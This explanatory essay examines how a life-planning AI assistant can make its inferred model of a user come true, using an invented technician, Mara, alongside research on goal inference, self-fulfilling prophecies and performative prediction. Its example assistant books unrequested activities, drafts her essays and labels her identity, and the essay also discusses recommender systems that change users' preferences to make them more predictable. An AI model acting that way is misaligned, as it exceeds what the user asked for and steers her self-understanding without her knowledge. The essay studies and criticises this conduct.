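# How an AI System Acting on an Inferred Life Plan Can Reshape a Person to Fit It

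## What an inferred life plan is and how an AI system builds one

An AI assistant that works with one person for months accumulates a record of what that person reads, writes, schedules and asks about. The system can use this record to infer the person's life plan and then act to advance it. A *life plan* is a person's loosely ordered set of long-term aims, which gives shorter-term choices their point. An *inferred plan* is the system's model of someone's life plan, based on their behaviour and words.

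Mara, an invented example, is a 24-year-old hospital laboratory technician whose assistant has access to her email, calendar and browser. Over one spring, it logs an evening course in organic chemistry, several searches about the medical school entrance exam, a long conversation about how kidneys filter blood, and regular Saturday sessions tutoring teenagers in science. It also logs two visits to a teacher-training programme's website and a message telling a friend that the tutoring is the best part of her week. The assistant concludes that Mara is working toward medical school. It then fills the free blocks in her calendar with hospital volunteering, drafts her application essays, and refers to her as "someone set on medicine" when she asks for advice on anything from sleep to rent.

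These actions could change what Mara chooses and how she sees herself until she matches the plan the assistant inferred. The match would then look like proof that the inference was right, even though the assistant helped produce it.

Nobody lies in this story, and medicine was a reasonable guess.

### Plans, preferences, goals and values

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the idea of a life plan its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted an account of a person's good that would not favour one way of living over another, and he based it on the plan that the person would have reason to choose. For Rawls, a life plan is rational if it meets two conditions. It must fit the principles of rational choice, given the facts of the person's situation. Among the plans that do, it must be the one the person would choose with "full deliberative rationality", aware of the relevant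 facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Happiness, in his account, is carrying out such a plan successfully.

For Rawls, the distant parts of a life plan stay vague, and the person fills in the detail as the time approaches. But the plan still influences which interests and desires the person goes on to form. So anyone who can set or nudge another person's plan gains some influence over what that person will later want.

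His definition also distinguishes the plan Mara has now, however half-formed, from the plan she would choose if she knew the facts and thought them through. The two are easy to confuse when software does the inferring. Her browsing history is some evidence of the first plan but much weaker evidence of the second, since a person can spend a year on a course that she would have dropped after one honest conversation with a working doctor.

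Rawls adapted the idea from the American idealist Josiah Royce, who thought of a person as a human life lived according to a plan. Royce opens his lectures in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908) by observing that people in his time were unsure what the best plan of human life was. Seibert, in *Wandering Crisis and Loyalty*, reads Royce's notion of loyalty as an art of joining conflicting impulses into a life-plan, practised by a self that always remains partly indeterminate. On that reading, Mara has yet to make a plan out of her pulls toward medicine and teaching, and there may be no finished plan for the assistant to discover. Royce also held that people say who they are by describing their purposes, so "someone set on medicine" is a claim about who Mara is as well as a forecast of what she will do.

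A life plan differs from the preferences, task goals and values that assistants already track. A preference is a choice of one thing over another, such as Mara's preference for early shifts. A task goal, such as submitting a form by Friday, ends when the task does. Values are harder to distinguish from plans. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as guiding principles that hold across situations and vary in importance from person to person. Mara values helping people, and she could act on that value in a clinic or a classroom. A life plan ranks one above the other, at least for now, and she can use it to decide which forms are worth submitting by Friday.

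### What the system maximises and what it infers

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and a system is trained or designed to maximise that score. It might give a point whenever Mara rates a reply as helpful, or whenever she completes a step toward the inferred plan. An *optimisation horizon* is how far into the future a system counts the results of its actions. An assistant with a horizon of one conversation counts only tonight's rating, while one with a horizon of five years can count an admission letter and everything it does along the way to make one more likely.

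*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that near-term training signals tend to reward interactions because they feel affirming in the moment, even though these interactions may wear down a user's autonomy and self-understanding over time. A system with a longer horizon can take that damage into account if its reward function penalizes it, but it can also take into account the benefits of having changed the user.

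An AI system can infer a person's aims from their actions. For each candidate aim, the system estimates how likely the observed actions would be if the person held that aim, and combines this with how common the aim is. Some systems do this with explicit probabilities. Newer ones give a record of the person's actions to a large language model and ask for an interpretation, which leaves the same weighing implicit.

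### Tempo

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a prototype of the second sort built at Stanford. Tempo runs on a laptop, takes screenshots, and turns them into statements of what the user is pursuing in life. Before it starts, the user answers twelve questions about roles, routines, sources of stress, recent changes and priorities, but none about goals.

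Tempo then works upward through four levels, building each from the one below. A vision-language model transcribes bundles of screenshots, and the system extracts *operations* from the transcripts, such as scrolling through search results. Operations record what happened on the screen but not why. Next, a language model groups operations into *actions*, the first level to include intent. For example, messaging a friend about a football match, searching for a player's retirement and reading his biography become one action, following up on the conversation. *Activities* are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive. The system proposes them, reconciles them with those it already holds, and treats them as provisional until they recur. The top level consists of *strivings*, psychologist Robert Emmons's term for the pursuits a person keeps returning to across different parts of life.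 The system uses one prompt to synthesise strivings from activities and a second to criticise the result, merge duplicates and adjust confidence.

In the first author's own data, Tempo went from everyday activities to a broad personal striving. Over several days he watched classical music performances, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped all of this under managing homesickness and cultural identity, which it placed under a striving to preserve family connections while living abroad.

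Users can then rewrite a striving, move an activity from one striving to another, or merge or remove entries, and later inferences must respect these edits. The system keeps an edited label word for word, passes it to every later round as a constraint, and blocks any automatic update that would rename, merge or delete it. If Mara changed "becoming a physician" to "finding work where I explain science to people", the system would keep the new wording until she changed it. It would do the same if she had written "becoming a surgeon" during one hopeful week in March.

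Sapkota and colleagues also built two small applications that act on the inferred strivings. When the first author browsed a family safety service late at night, a version without the strivings suggested that he compare products or bookmark the page. The version with them suggested that he reserve half an hour before his next assignment to finish the evaluation and write to his parents. A coaching prototype told him that the grounding parts of his life were being squeezed into the margins. Both messages are kind and plausibly good advice, but they rest on a motive that the software inferred.

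### What fourteen people made of their inferred strivings

Fourteen people used Tempo for seven days and then rated its output in a laboratory session. On a scale from −3 to +3, the strivings averaged 1.25 for accuracy, and 80% scored 1 or higher. That is a good result for a week of noisy screenshots, but "accuracy" meant only that a striving was factually grounded in observed behaviour. Two stripped-down versions of the system did about as well, at 79% each. When Sapkota and colleagues asked whether the whole set of strivings reflected what mattered to participants, rather than what they happened to do, the full system averaged 0.57 and the version with neither the hierarchy nor the self-description averaged 0.07. The hierarchy clearly helps, but 0.57 is not far above the midpoint, and this rating comes closest to measuring a life plan.

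The self-description raised ratings of how well individual strivings matched people's priorities, but the system made confident mistakes when it relied on the description too much. One participant had to point out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

Another finding that bears directly on Mara is that several participants accepted strivings without checking the behavioural evidence, because they found what the system said validating. Sapkota and colleagues connect this with the Barnum effect, in which people read a vague personality description as uniquely their own. Such approval is weak evidence that an inference is correct, and any system that treats it as confirmation will overestimate how accurate its model is.

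Some participants behaved differently because they knew Tempo was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. The strivings inferred from that week may reflect how these participants wanted to be seen. Some participants became less aware of the system within days, and one forgot it was running.

In the third observation, a participant could tell that a striving was wrong but could not say what the right one was. "I don't really know what the goal is myself," this person said, and asked the system to generate a few options. The request is sensible, but it means that the correction step, which is supposed to bring in the person's own knowledge, would draw on options written by the system. Another participant said that one version used descriptions she would never have applied to herself but should perhaps consider using in future.

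The study could not show whether strivings change the people they describe, because participants saw none of the strivings until the week was over. Until then, only being observed could affect their behaviour. One week is also too short to establish that any of these pursuits is stable.

### A month of conversation

Yun and colleagues used a different source of evidence, conversations with a chatbot, and could compare the model's inferences with people's own answers. Twenty people chatted with a companion bot called Day over about 24 days on average and filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values on a six-point scale. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on that person's behalf.

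The model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. But two answers picked uniformly at random on a six-point scale land within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the chats carried a moderate amount of information about people's values. In a blind comparison, 75% of participants preferred the profile from their own questionnaire and 25% preferred the model's.

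The model tended to overstate how much participants valued self-direction and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the training data, in which case collecting more chats from the same person would not remove it. The model also treated a topic's absence from the chats as evidence that the person did not care about it. One man had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 on the grounds that the subject had never come up. The model could also give surprising weight to thin evidence, as when it cited a participant's cheap kebab lunch in concluding that he did not care much about being wealthy.

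What the first man did next is more interesting than the error. He read the model's explanation and agreed with it: he just didn't think about national security. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Perhaps he had overrated the value on the questionnaire and the model put him right. The study has no way to tell these apart, because its only standard is what people report about themselves, and the explanation had just changed the report. (Experiments on labels and self-perception address this more directly.)

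The participants were 23 on average, and many were moving to another country or starting a degree or career. This limits how far the results generalise, but makes them fairly relevant to a 24-year-old technician.

### Why the same actions fit several aims

Some of the problems in both studies come from imperfect software, which will improve, but others arise because behaviour often does not show what a person is trying to do. Sapkota and colleagues describe someone who researches a new city, works out the budget in a spreadsheet and texts a partner about schools. This person may be building a stable home for a growing family, or leaving a community where they no longer belong. The researchers argue that more data and better models cannot always show which is true.

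A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose for simplicity that Mara's assistant considers only two aims, medicine and teaching, and treats her actions as independent of one another once the aim is fixed. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of action 1 if medicine ÷ probability if teaching) × (the same ratio for action 2) × …

The numbers in this example are invented. Taking organic chemistry is 1.2 times as likely for a future doctor as for a future science teacher. The exam searches are three times as likely for a future doctor, and the Saturday tutoring is three times as likely for a future teacher. Multiplying the three ratios (1.2 × 3 × 1/3) gives 1.2 in favour of medicine. If the assistant began with even odds, it should now put medicine at about 55%. If it began at 4 to 1, because hospital technicians apply to medical school more often than to teacher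 training, it should put medicine at about 83%. Mara did the same things in both cases, so most of the apparent confidence in the second comes from what other people like her tend to do.

More data does not help by itself, because an action that is equally likely under both aims has a ratio of 1, and a thousand hours of it leave the odds unchanged. The calculation also gives no weight to aims missing from the list. Mara might want both careers in sequence, be taking chemistry to please her father, or be undecided in a way that no single aim captures. A system that must fill in a "goal" field will enter a goal even in these cases.

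All of this assumes that aims lead to actions. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) cites research showing that behaviour also forms preferences. Spending a Saturday on the ward can make Mara want to spend another there. By putting that Saturday in her calendar, the assistant also helps add an action to her record that counts as evidence that she wants to pursue medicine.

### Assistants that remember and act

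Much of what Mara's assistant needs already exists. Yun and colleagues describe memory and stored representations of the user as core mechanisms of many commercial chatbots. Proactive agents also anticipate what a user needs and act without being asked, though Sapkota and colleagues note that they typically stay close to the current task, such as suggesting a calendar slot during a conversation about scheduling. An agent with both memory and proactivity could fill a calendar as Mara's assistant does. Even if no product on the market maintains an explicit model of a user's life plan, ordinary memory of stated goals would be enough to start the process.

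Such memory tends to become outdated. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and six memory systems on simulated conversations covering weeks to months, in which users changed their preferences, activities and long-term goals. The systems often reused information that the user had since revised or withdrawn. In a hand-checked sample of 25 faulty recommendations, 16 came from failing to drop an outdated memory. For example, one simulated user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels was recommended a historical biography. The memory systems ran on a small, older model, so current agents may well do better. Mara's assistant would make the same mistake if it kept booking ward shifts after she had told it about the teaching programme.

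People also act on what assistants write for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations, found that assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions and that users appeared to follow them word for word. An application essay is similar, but it matters more to how the writer sees herself. She has to explain why she wants to be a doctor, and many applicants find out whether they do by struggling to answer. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human–computer interaction, raises the broader concern that AI involvement in identity-defining tasks can replace formative self-exploration with a generic narrative.

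Before such agents were common, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discussed both the appeal and the danger of a "personal AI to further life goals", which it presents as the natural extension of an assistant that carries out requests. This AI would understand its user's long-term goals and look for opportunities to advance them. For a runner trying to improve over long distances, for example, it would suggest routes, keep the training in mind when answering questions about food, and offer encouragement at the right moment. The paper compares its role to that of a coach or a trusted adviser. It would probably need deep access to the user's digital and physical life, including as an ambient observer, and the user would need full confidence that it was working solely for the user's goals and under the user's direction.

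The runner is an easy case because the runner has chosen the goal and the assistant knows it. Gabriel and colleagues are more worried about assistants that try to learn what people really want and help them choose better. They write that people who depend on such assistants could end up out of the loop, unable to be sure that they control their own lives. They tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user on request and in the way the user expects.

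Mara's calendar clearly fails that test, since she never asked for the volunteering, and so do the essays. The phrase "someone set on medicine" is harder to judge because it appears in advice about sleep and rent that she did ask for.

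## How a model of a person can make itself true

Mara's assistant books her ward shifts and also counts her attendance as evidence that she wants to be a doctor. A model used in this way can become a *self-confirming model*, one that fits a person partly because actions based on it changed them. Some of these models are harmless, and people even pay for a few of them. The failure that threatens Mara needs three conditions to hold together:

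1. The system acts on the inferred plan.
2. Those actions move the person toward the plan, relative to the no-system baseline.
3. The system, its developer or the person counts the resulting fit as evidence for the plan.

The *no-system baseline* is how the person's aims and choices would have developed without the system's influence. Without the assistant, Mara might have drifted toward medicine anyway, or quit chemistry in May, so comparing how she was in March with how she was in December would not measure the assistant's effect on her.

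Miscounting evidence can by itself make an assistant far too confident. In the earlier calculation, Mara's own actions moved the odds from even to 1.2 to 1 in favour of medicine, or about 55%. Suppose the assistant then books four ward shifts and she attends them all. Suppose also that a future doctor is three times as likely as a future teacher to volunteer unprompted, and the assistant applies this ratio to each shift. The odds rise by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, to about 97 to 1, and the assistant is now 99% sure. But most people keep an appointment already in their calendar, whatever career they want. If a future doctor is only 1.1 times as likely to attend a booked shift, the odds should be 1.2 × 1.1⁴, or about 1.76 to 1, which is 64%.

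An assistant could make this mistake even if Mara had not changed at all, but that would be ordinary confirmation bias. The sociologist Biggs makes the same distinction in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). He requires that the belief bring about the reality, not just seem to, and that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, but they all know this, so their convention does not meet the second requirement.

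### Four test cases

Suppose Mara had decided on medicine at sixteen and would have applied no matter what software she used. The assistant infers this correctly, books the shifts, and later records her application. It has not changed her aim, so the application is good evidence for the inference. Biggs calls this sequence, in which belief follows reality, an "inductively derived prophecy". Because it is common, people readily assume it in cases where the belief caused the outcome.

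Competent help can change results without changing aims. If the assistant catches a deadline that Mara would have missed, the forecast "she will apply this year" comes true partly because of the assistant, even though the assistant was right about what she wanted. The definition concerns a person's aims and the choices that express them, so a developer who checks the inference by counting applications would mistake the effect of useful reminders for accurate inference.

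Now suppose Mara tells the assistant in January that she wants to apply this year and asks it to hold her to that. In February she is ready to drop chemistry, but the assistant reminds her of what she said, and she stays. The assistant has influenced her decision, and its model of her is self-confirming. But the plan was Mara's, and she knows why she is still in the class, so nobody has drawn a false conclusion (whether a coach can still wrong the person who hired them is a separate question about autonomy). The assistant would go wrong the following January if it treated her year of steady study as proof that medicine was her deepest aim and renewed the plan without asking her.

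A person can also resist a wrong inference. Mara deletes the ward shifts and writes that she is looking at teaching. The assistant's model is not making itself true here, because its actions did not move her toward the plan it inferred, and the model now fits her worse than before. If the assistant keeps using the old plan, it repeats the error that Uddin and colleagues found in memory systems that reused withdrawn information.

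A suggestion that reveals a real but unnoticed aim is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant remarks that Mara talks about tutoring more warmly than about anything else. She hadn't noticed this, thinks about it for a week, and applies for teacher training. Without the remark, she might have taken years to apply. The assistant acted, Mara's choices changed relative to the baseline, and everyone takes the outcome as evidence that the remark was right. If we applied the definition literally, we would have to condemn this case, but we shouldn't, because the remark was right.

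We can judge how much evidence Mara's response provides with a test Biggs suggests, which is to imagine a different belief and ask whether the outcome would have changed with it. Suppose the assistant had made an equally warm remark about medicine. If Mara would have shrugged, her response to the remark about teaching is informative, and it is correct to count it. If she would have thought for a week and then applied to medical school, her response shows only that she takes suggestions. The condition about evidence should therefore apply only when someone gives the fit more weight than it deserves after accounting for the system's part in producing it.

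The drawback of this repair is that nobody can give Mara both remarks and compare the results, so a judgment about one person usually rests on a guess about what she would otherwise have done. The mathematics of self-confirming models mostly deals with many people at once, where the comparison is at least possible.

### From bank runs to fixed points

The sociologist Merton (1948) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton observed that predicting a bank's collapse affects what depositors do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads to behaviour that makes it true. He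 called the result "a reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and short of other jobs, then accepted work from employers facing strikes. The unionists were right that strikebreaking happened but wrong about its cause. Merton could show this because he had something close to a baseline. Strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them.

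His requirement that the first belief be false fits the case of the solvent bank better than Mara's, because in March she may have had no settled plan for the assistant to get wrong. Biggs discusses a similar difficulty with police who attack an unruly crowd and then find it violent. He avoids having to decide whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand by widening the requirement to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". An arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality. An inferred plan can be arbitrary in this sense even if it was a sensible guess.

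Economists started from the opposite worry, that forecasts would defeat themselves. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not make forecasting possible, because any forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani published a formal reply, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon published another, on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

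Let p be the published prediction and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication, both between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if R(p) = p. On a graph of R(p) against p, this happens where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because no outcome is lower than 0, and ends on or below it at p = 1, because no outcome is higher than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a prediction published at that point will be correct. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable region to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

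The argument proves that a correct prediction exists but doesn't give the forecaster a practical way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct prediction also doesn't exist in every setting. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

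The fixed point reassured social scientists because it meant that a published forecast could still be correct. It is less reassuring for Mara, because the argument holds whatever the reason R(p) equals p. The forecast may match what people were going to do anyway, or they may have done it because of the forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible. An undecided person who takes cues from an assistant is somewhat like a tracker who follows only the assistant.

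### Retraining until the model fits

Software can reach a consistent prediction without anybody intending it, whereas a forecaster in the 1954 argument would have to work one out in advance. Developers deploy a model, collect data from its users, retrain the model on those data and deploy it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) analysed this loop in the original *Performative Prediction*, whose title refers to prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

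Their central device is the *distribution map*, a function from each possible model to the data that people would generate if that model were in use. Standard machine learning assumes that this map is constant, so the data stay the same whichever model the developer picks. If the map varies, a developer can look for a *stable point*, a model that looks optimal on the data produced by its own use. Retraining at a stable point returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the model helps produce never give the developer a reason to change it.

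Take a large group of people like Mara, whose records are so similar that the assistant gives them all the same probability p of applying to medical school. The higher p is, the more ward shifts it books and the more often it brings up medicine. Suppose that the share who then apply is

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If p is 0, the assistant doesn't bring up the subject and 20% apply, so the baseline without the system is 0.2. These numbers are invented to illustrate what retraining does.

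The developers first train on records from before the launch and get p = 0.2, which is correct for people the assistant has not yet influenced. After the launch, the assistant acts on this prediction and raises the share who apply to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The model's prediction is now too low, so the developers retrain it to 0.32, and the share rises to 0.392. The next rounds give 0.435 and 0.461, and the process settles at 0.5, where the model predicts 0.5 for everyone and half of them apply. The model then has perfect *calibration*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of every 100 people, 20 would have applied unprompted and 30 more apply because of the assistant, assuming that it discourages nobody from applying.

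The launch accounts for only 12 of those 30. The other 18 come from retraining, as the developers repeatedly correct what looks like an underestimate. A careful trial of the first version, comparing people with and without the assistant, would have measured only the 12.

For any straight line R(p) = a + bp with b below 1, the stable point is a/(1 − b), which is quite sensitive to b. With a = 0.2, the stable point is about 0.29 when b = 0.3 and 0.8 when b = 0.75. Nobody has measured b for a life-planning assistant, so the example cannot show how large the effect would be in practice.

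Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map, is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model.
- β is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) changes as the data or the model change.
- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

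If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, because each round brings any two different models closer together. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, if the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the slope, 0.6. The distance from the stable point, 0.5, then shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18, 0.108 and 0.065.

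A model that has converged is stable, but it may not be good, even as a predictor. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions, no matter how the predictions influence outcomes. He also proved that such predictions can be as inaccurate as possible and explain none of the variation between people. He notes that, from the data alone, the model might seem to have no influence and be "just a great predictor".

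The example above is one of these worst cases. At p = 0.5 the average squared error is 0.25, the largest for any number the assistant could act on. Acting on 0 would reduce it to 0.2. Acting on 1 would do the same, because 80% would then apply and the prediction would be wrong only for the other 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means that a system can improve its score by changing the people it predicts. Retraining does not aim to do this, since each round takes the current data as given, but it still changes people.

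Checking calibration separately for younger people, technicians or evening students would not necessarily help, because Perdomo's result covers multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires predictions to match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall.

### Two stable points from one population

Suppose that people respond more sharply in the middle of the range. If the assistant acts on any p below 0.3, 10% apply, and if it acts on any p above 0.7, 90% apply. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the share who apply rises in a straight line from 10% to 90%. Retraining then settles at either 0.1 or 0.9, which are both stable points. A model at exactly 0.5 would also reproduce itself, because 50% would apply, but even the smallest error would lead retraining away from 0.5. From 0.51, retraining gives 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and then 0.9.

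Suppose two companies launch the same assistant among identical groups of people, but one starts with p = 0.45 and the other with p = 0.55, perhaps because they bought different survey data. Over three rounds, the first company's estimate falls to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.1, while the second's rises to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9. The first company concludes that people like Mara rarely want medicine and the second that they nearly always do, although it was the difference in starting estimates that determined which life most of them will follow.

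Both models are calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.09. But with no assistant, 10% would have applied. The first company's model accurately predicts what people would have done anyway, while the second's is equally accurate about a group in which the company changed the choices of 80 people in every 100. Neither company could tell from its model's accuracy whether it had changed people's choices.

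Starting with a correct estimate would have protected people here, since a model trained on records from before the launch would begin at 0.1 and stay there. In the earlier example, though, the developers began with exactly the right number and still ended at 0.5. Better initial inference can therefore help, but it doesn't remove the problem.

The slope of the middle stretch is 2, which is above the convergence theorem's limit of 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees a single destination. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the ratio ρ = εβ/γ exceeds 1 even slightly, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This holds even for squared error and straight-line responses. The difficulty comes from having many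 parameters. With a single number p, anyone can find the stable points by drawing the curve.

Real assistants may not respond smoothly to p. An assistant might book nothing until p passes 0.5 and then fill the calendar. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted scores fall below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. When outcomes jump like this, a stable model may not exist. If everyone does the opposite of the prediction, so that the outcome is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

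That escape works only if people react against the prediction. If a higher p never lowers the share who apply, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, even if it has jumps, because only a downward jump could let it miss the diagonal. So an assistant that pulls people toward its guesses always has at least one guess that would prove correct.

Farina and Perdomo also found a way to achieve stability when no single stable point exists. If a system retrains on its entire history and then picks at random among the models it has used, the mixture becomes stable on average under common loss functions, however people respond. They offer this as an explanation of why ordinary training methods tend not to produce runaway feedback. The result is useful to developers who want a stable model, but such a model may still have moved its users far from the baseline.

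### Accurate medical models that do harm

The clearest analysis of how such a model can pass its checks while hurting people comes from medicine, where hospitals use outcome prediction models to help decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) examines when a model could harm patients and still appear to perform well afterwards.

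Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre wants to give it to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore keeps treating patients who gain nothing from radiotherapy and stops treating those who would have benefited.

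In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy of giving everyone radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, and their survival falls to 30%, so 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

The usual check would show an improvement. It measures *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks people by risk. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor as lower risk than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because the centre withdrew treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours. The model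 had already predicted that these patients would do worse than the others, and losing treatment widened the gap.

A rising AUC does not always mean harm. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then begun successfully treating the patients with the best prospects, the AUC would also have risen, and the model would have done good. A model can also save lives while losing accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospital readmission models. A high predicted risk prompts follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction turns out wrong. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell would therefore sometimes withdraw models that worked.

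Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital, which previously treated either everyone or no one, now treats patients whose score passes a threshold. In their simulations, some models were harmful even though their AUC stayed stable or rose, and this did not require extreme treatment effects. They leave more complex cases to future work, including harm to a subgroup that the model's features do not identify.

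Their other main result is that if one unchanged model is calibrated on both the historical data and the data collected after deployment, then for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect. Calibration before deployment means that the predicted survival rate for a group equals the group's old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates must be equal. Because such a model has made no difference to outcomes, van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for deciding treatment.

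This is consistent with the example in which a calibrated model had changed 30 people in every 100, because that model had been retrained. The assistant's original model predicted 0.2, which was calibrated before launch but too low afterwards, when 32% applied. That 12-point gap showed the model's influence. The developers then retrained the model to close the gap, and by the time its prediction reached 0.5, it fitted the new data perfectly and would have failed badly on the old. Similarly, the radiotherapy model's prediction of 50% survival for fast-growing tumours is wrong once survival drops to 30%, but a retrained version would predict 30% and be calibrated again.

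The theorem also requires the model to assign the two groups different probabilities. An assistant that assigned everyone the same p could talk ten people into medicine and ten others out of it without changing the total. The model would stay calibrated even though twenty people had changed course.

### From patients to life plans

As in the radiotherapy example, a prediction about a person selects an action, the action changes the outcome, and the changed outcome can make the prediction look better. The action can also be to withhold something, as it was in that example. Suppose Mara's assistant ranks its users by how likely they are to become teachers and mentions training deadlines only to those near the top. Mara is near the bottom, so she isn't told about the deadline, misses it and stays on the path to medicine, though the assistant never recommended medicine. People who had already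 settled on teaching apply anyway, so the ranking becomes more accurate, while the people whom a reminder would have helped most never receive one.

Harm is harder to show for the assistant than for the radiotherapy policy. Nearly everyone agrees that surviving six months is better than dying, so a fall in survival shows that the policy did harm. Applying to medical school is neither good nor bad in itself. If the assistant leads 30 extra people to apply, some of them may always be glad they did, so we would need to show more than its influence to conclude that it wronged them.

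A prediction about a tumour can also affect its growth only through treatment, and the doctors could keep the score to themselves. Mara hears her assistant's prediction every time it calls her "someone set on medicine", so the description can affect her even if the assistant never books a shift. Hospitals can count deaths without using the model, but the main evidence about a life plan is what the person says and does, which the description can also change. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study, for example, came to agree with the model's description of him after reading its explanation.

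Calibration means less for one person than for a group. Mara either applies or does not, and neither outcome can show whether a probability of 0.5 was right. Her assistant would have to check its calibration on a series of smaller predictions, such as whether she attends a shift or opens an article on admissions, and it arranges many of those occasions itself.

The basic framework may differ most from Mara's life in that it has no memory. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, using the same model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. The response function 0.2 + 0.6p works like this, so if the developers switched the assistant off, the share applying would return to 20% at once. Farina and Perdomo extend their results to settings where the data depend on the whole history of models, which is closer to how people behave. After two years of ward shifts, Mara has friends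 at the hospital, a half-finished chemistry course and a family that tells everyone she is going to be a doctor, and she would still have them if the assistant were switched off.

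## Incentives to make people more predictable

When developers retrain Mara's assistant, nothing rewards them for changing what she wants. They correct a number, and people change as a side effect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019) about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they already like. The algorithm can then show them items they are likely to click on. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

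A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes this passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes. It argues that present systems probably do not, because changing people is hard and any gain in predictability could be lost in noise. An algorithm may gain far more by matching items to the preferences people already have. The post also distinguishes changing preferences from gaining information, since someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without having changed what they want.

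### Easier to predict, easier to satisfy, more profitable

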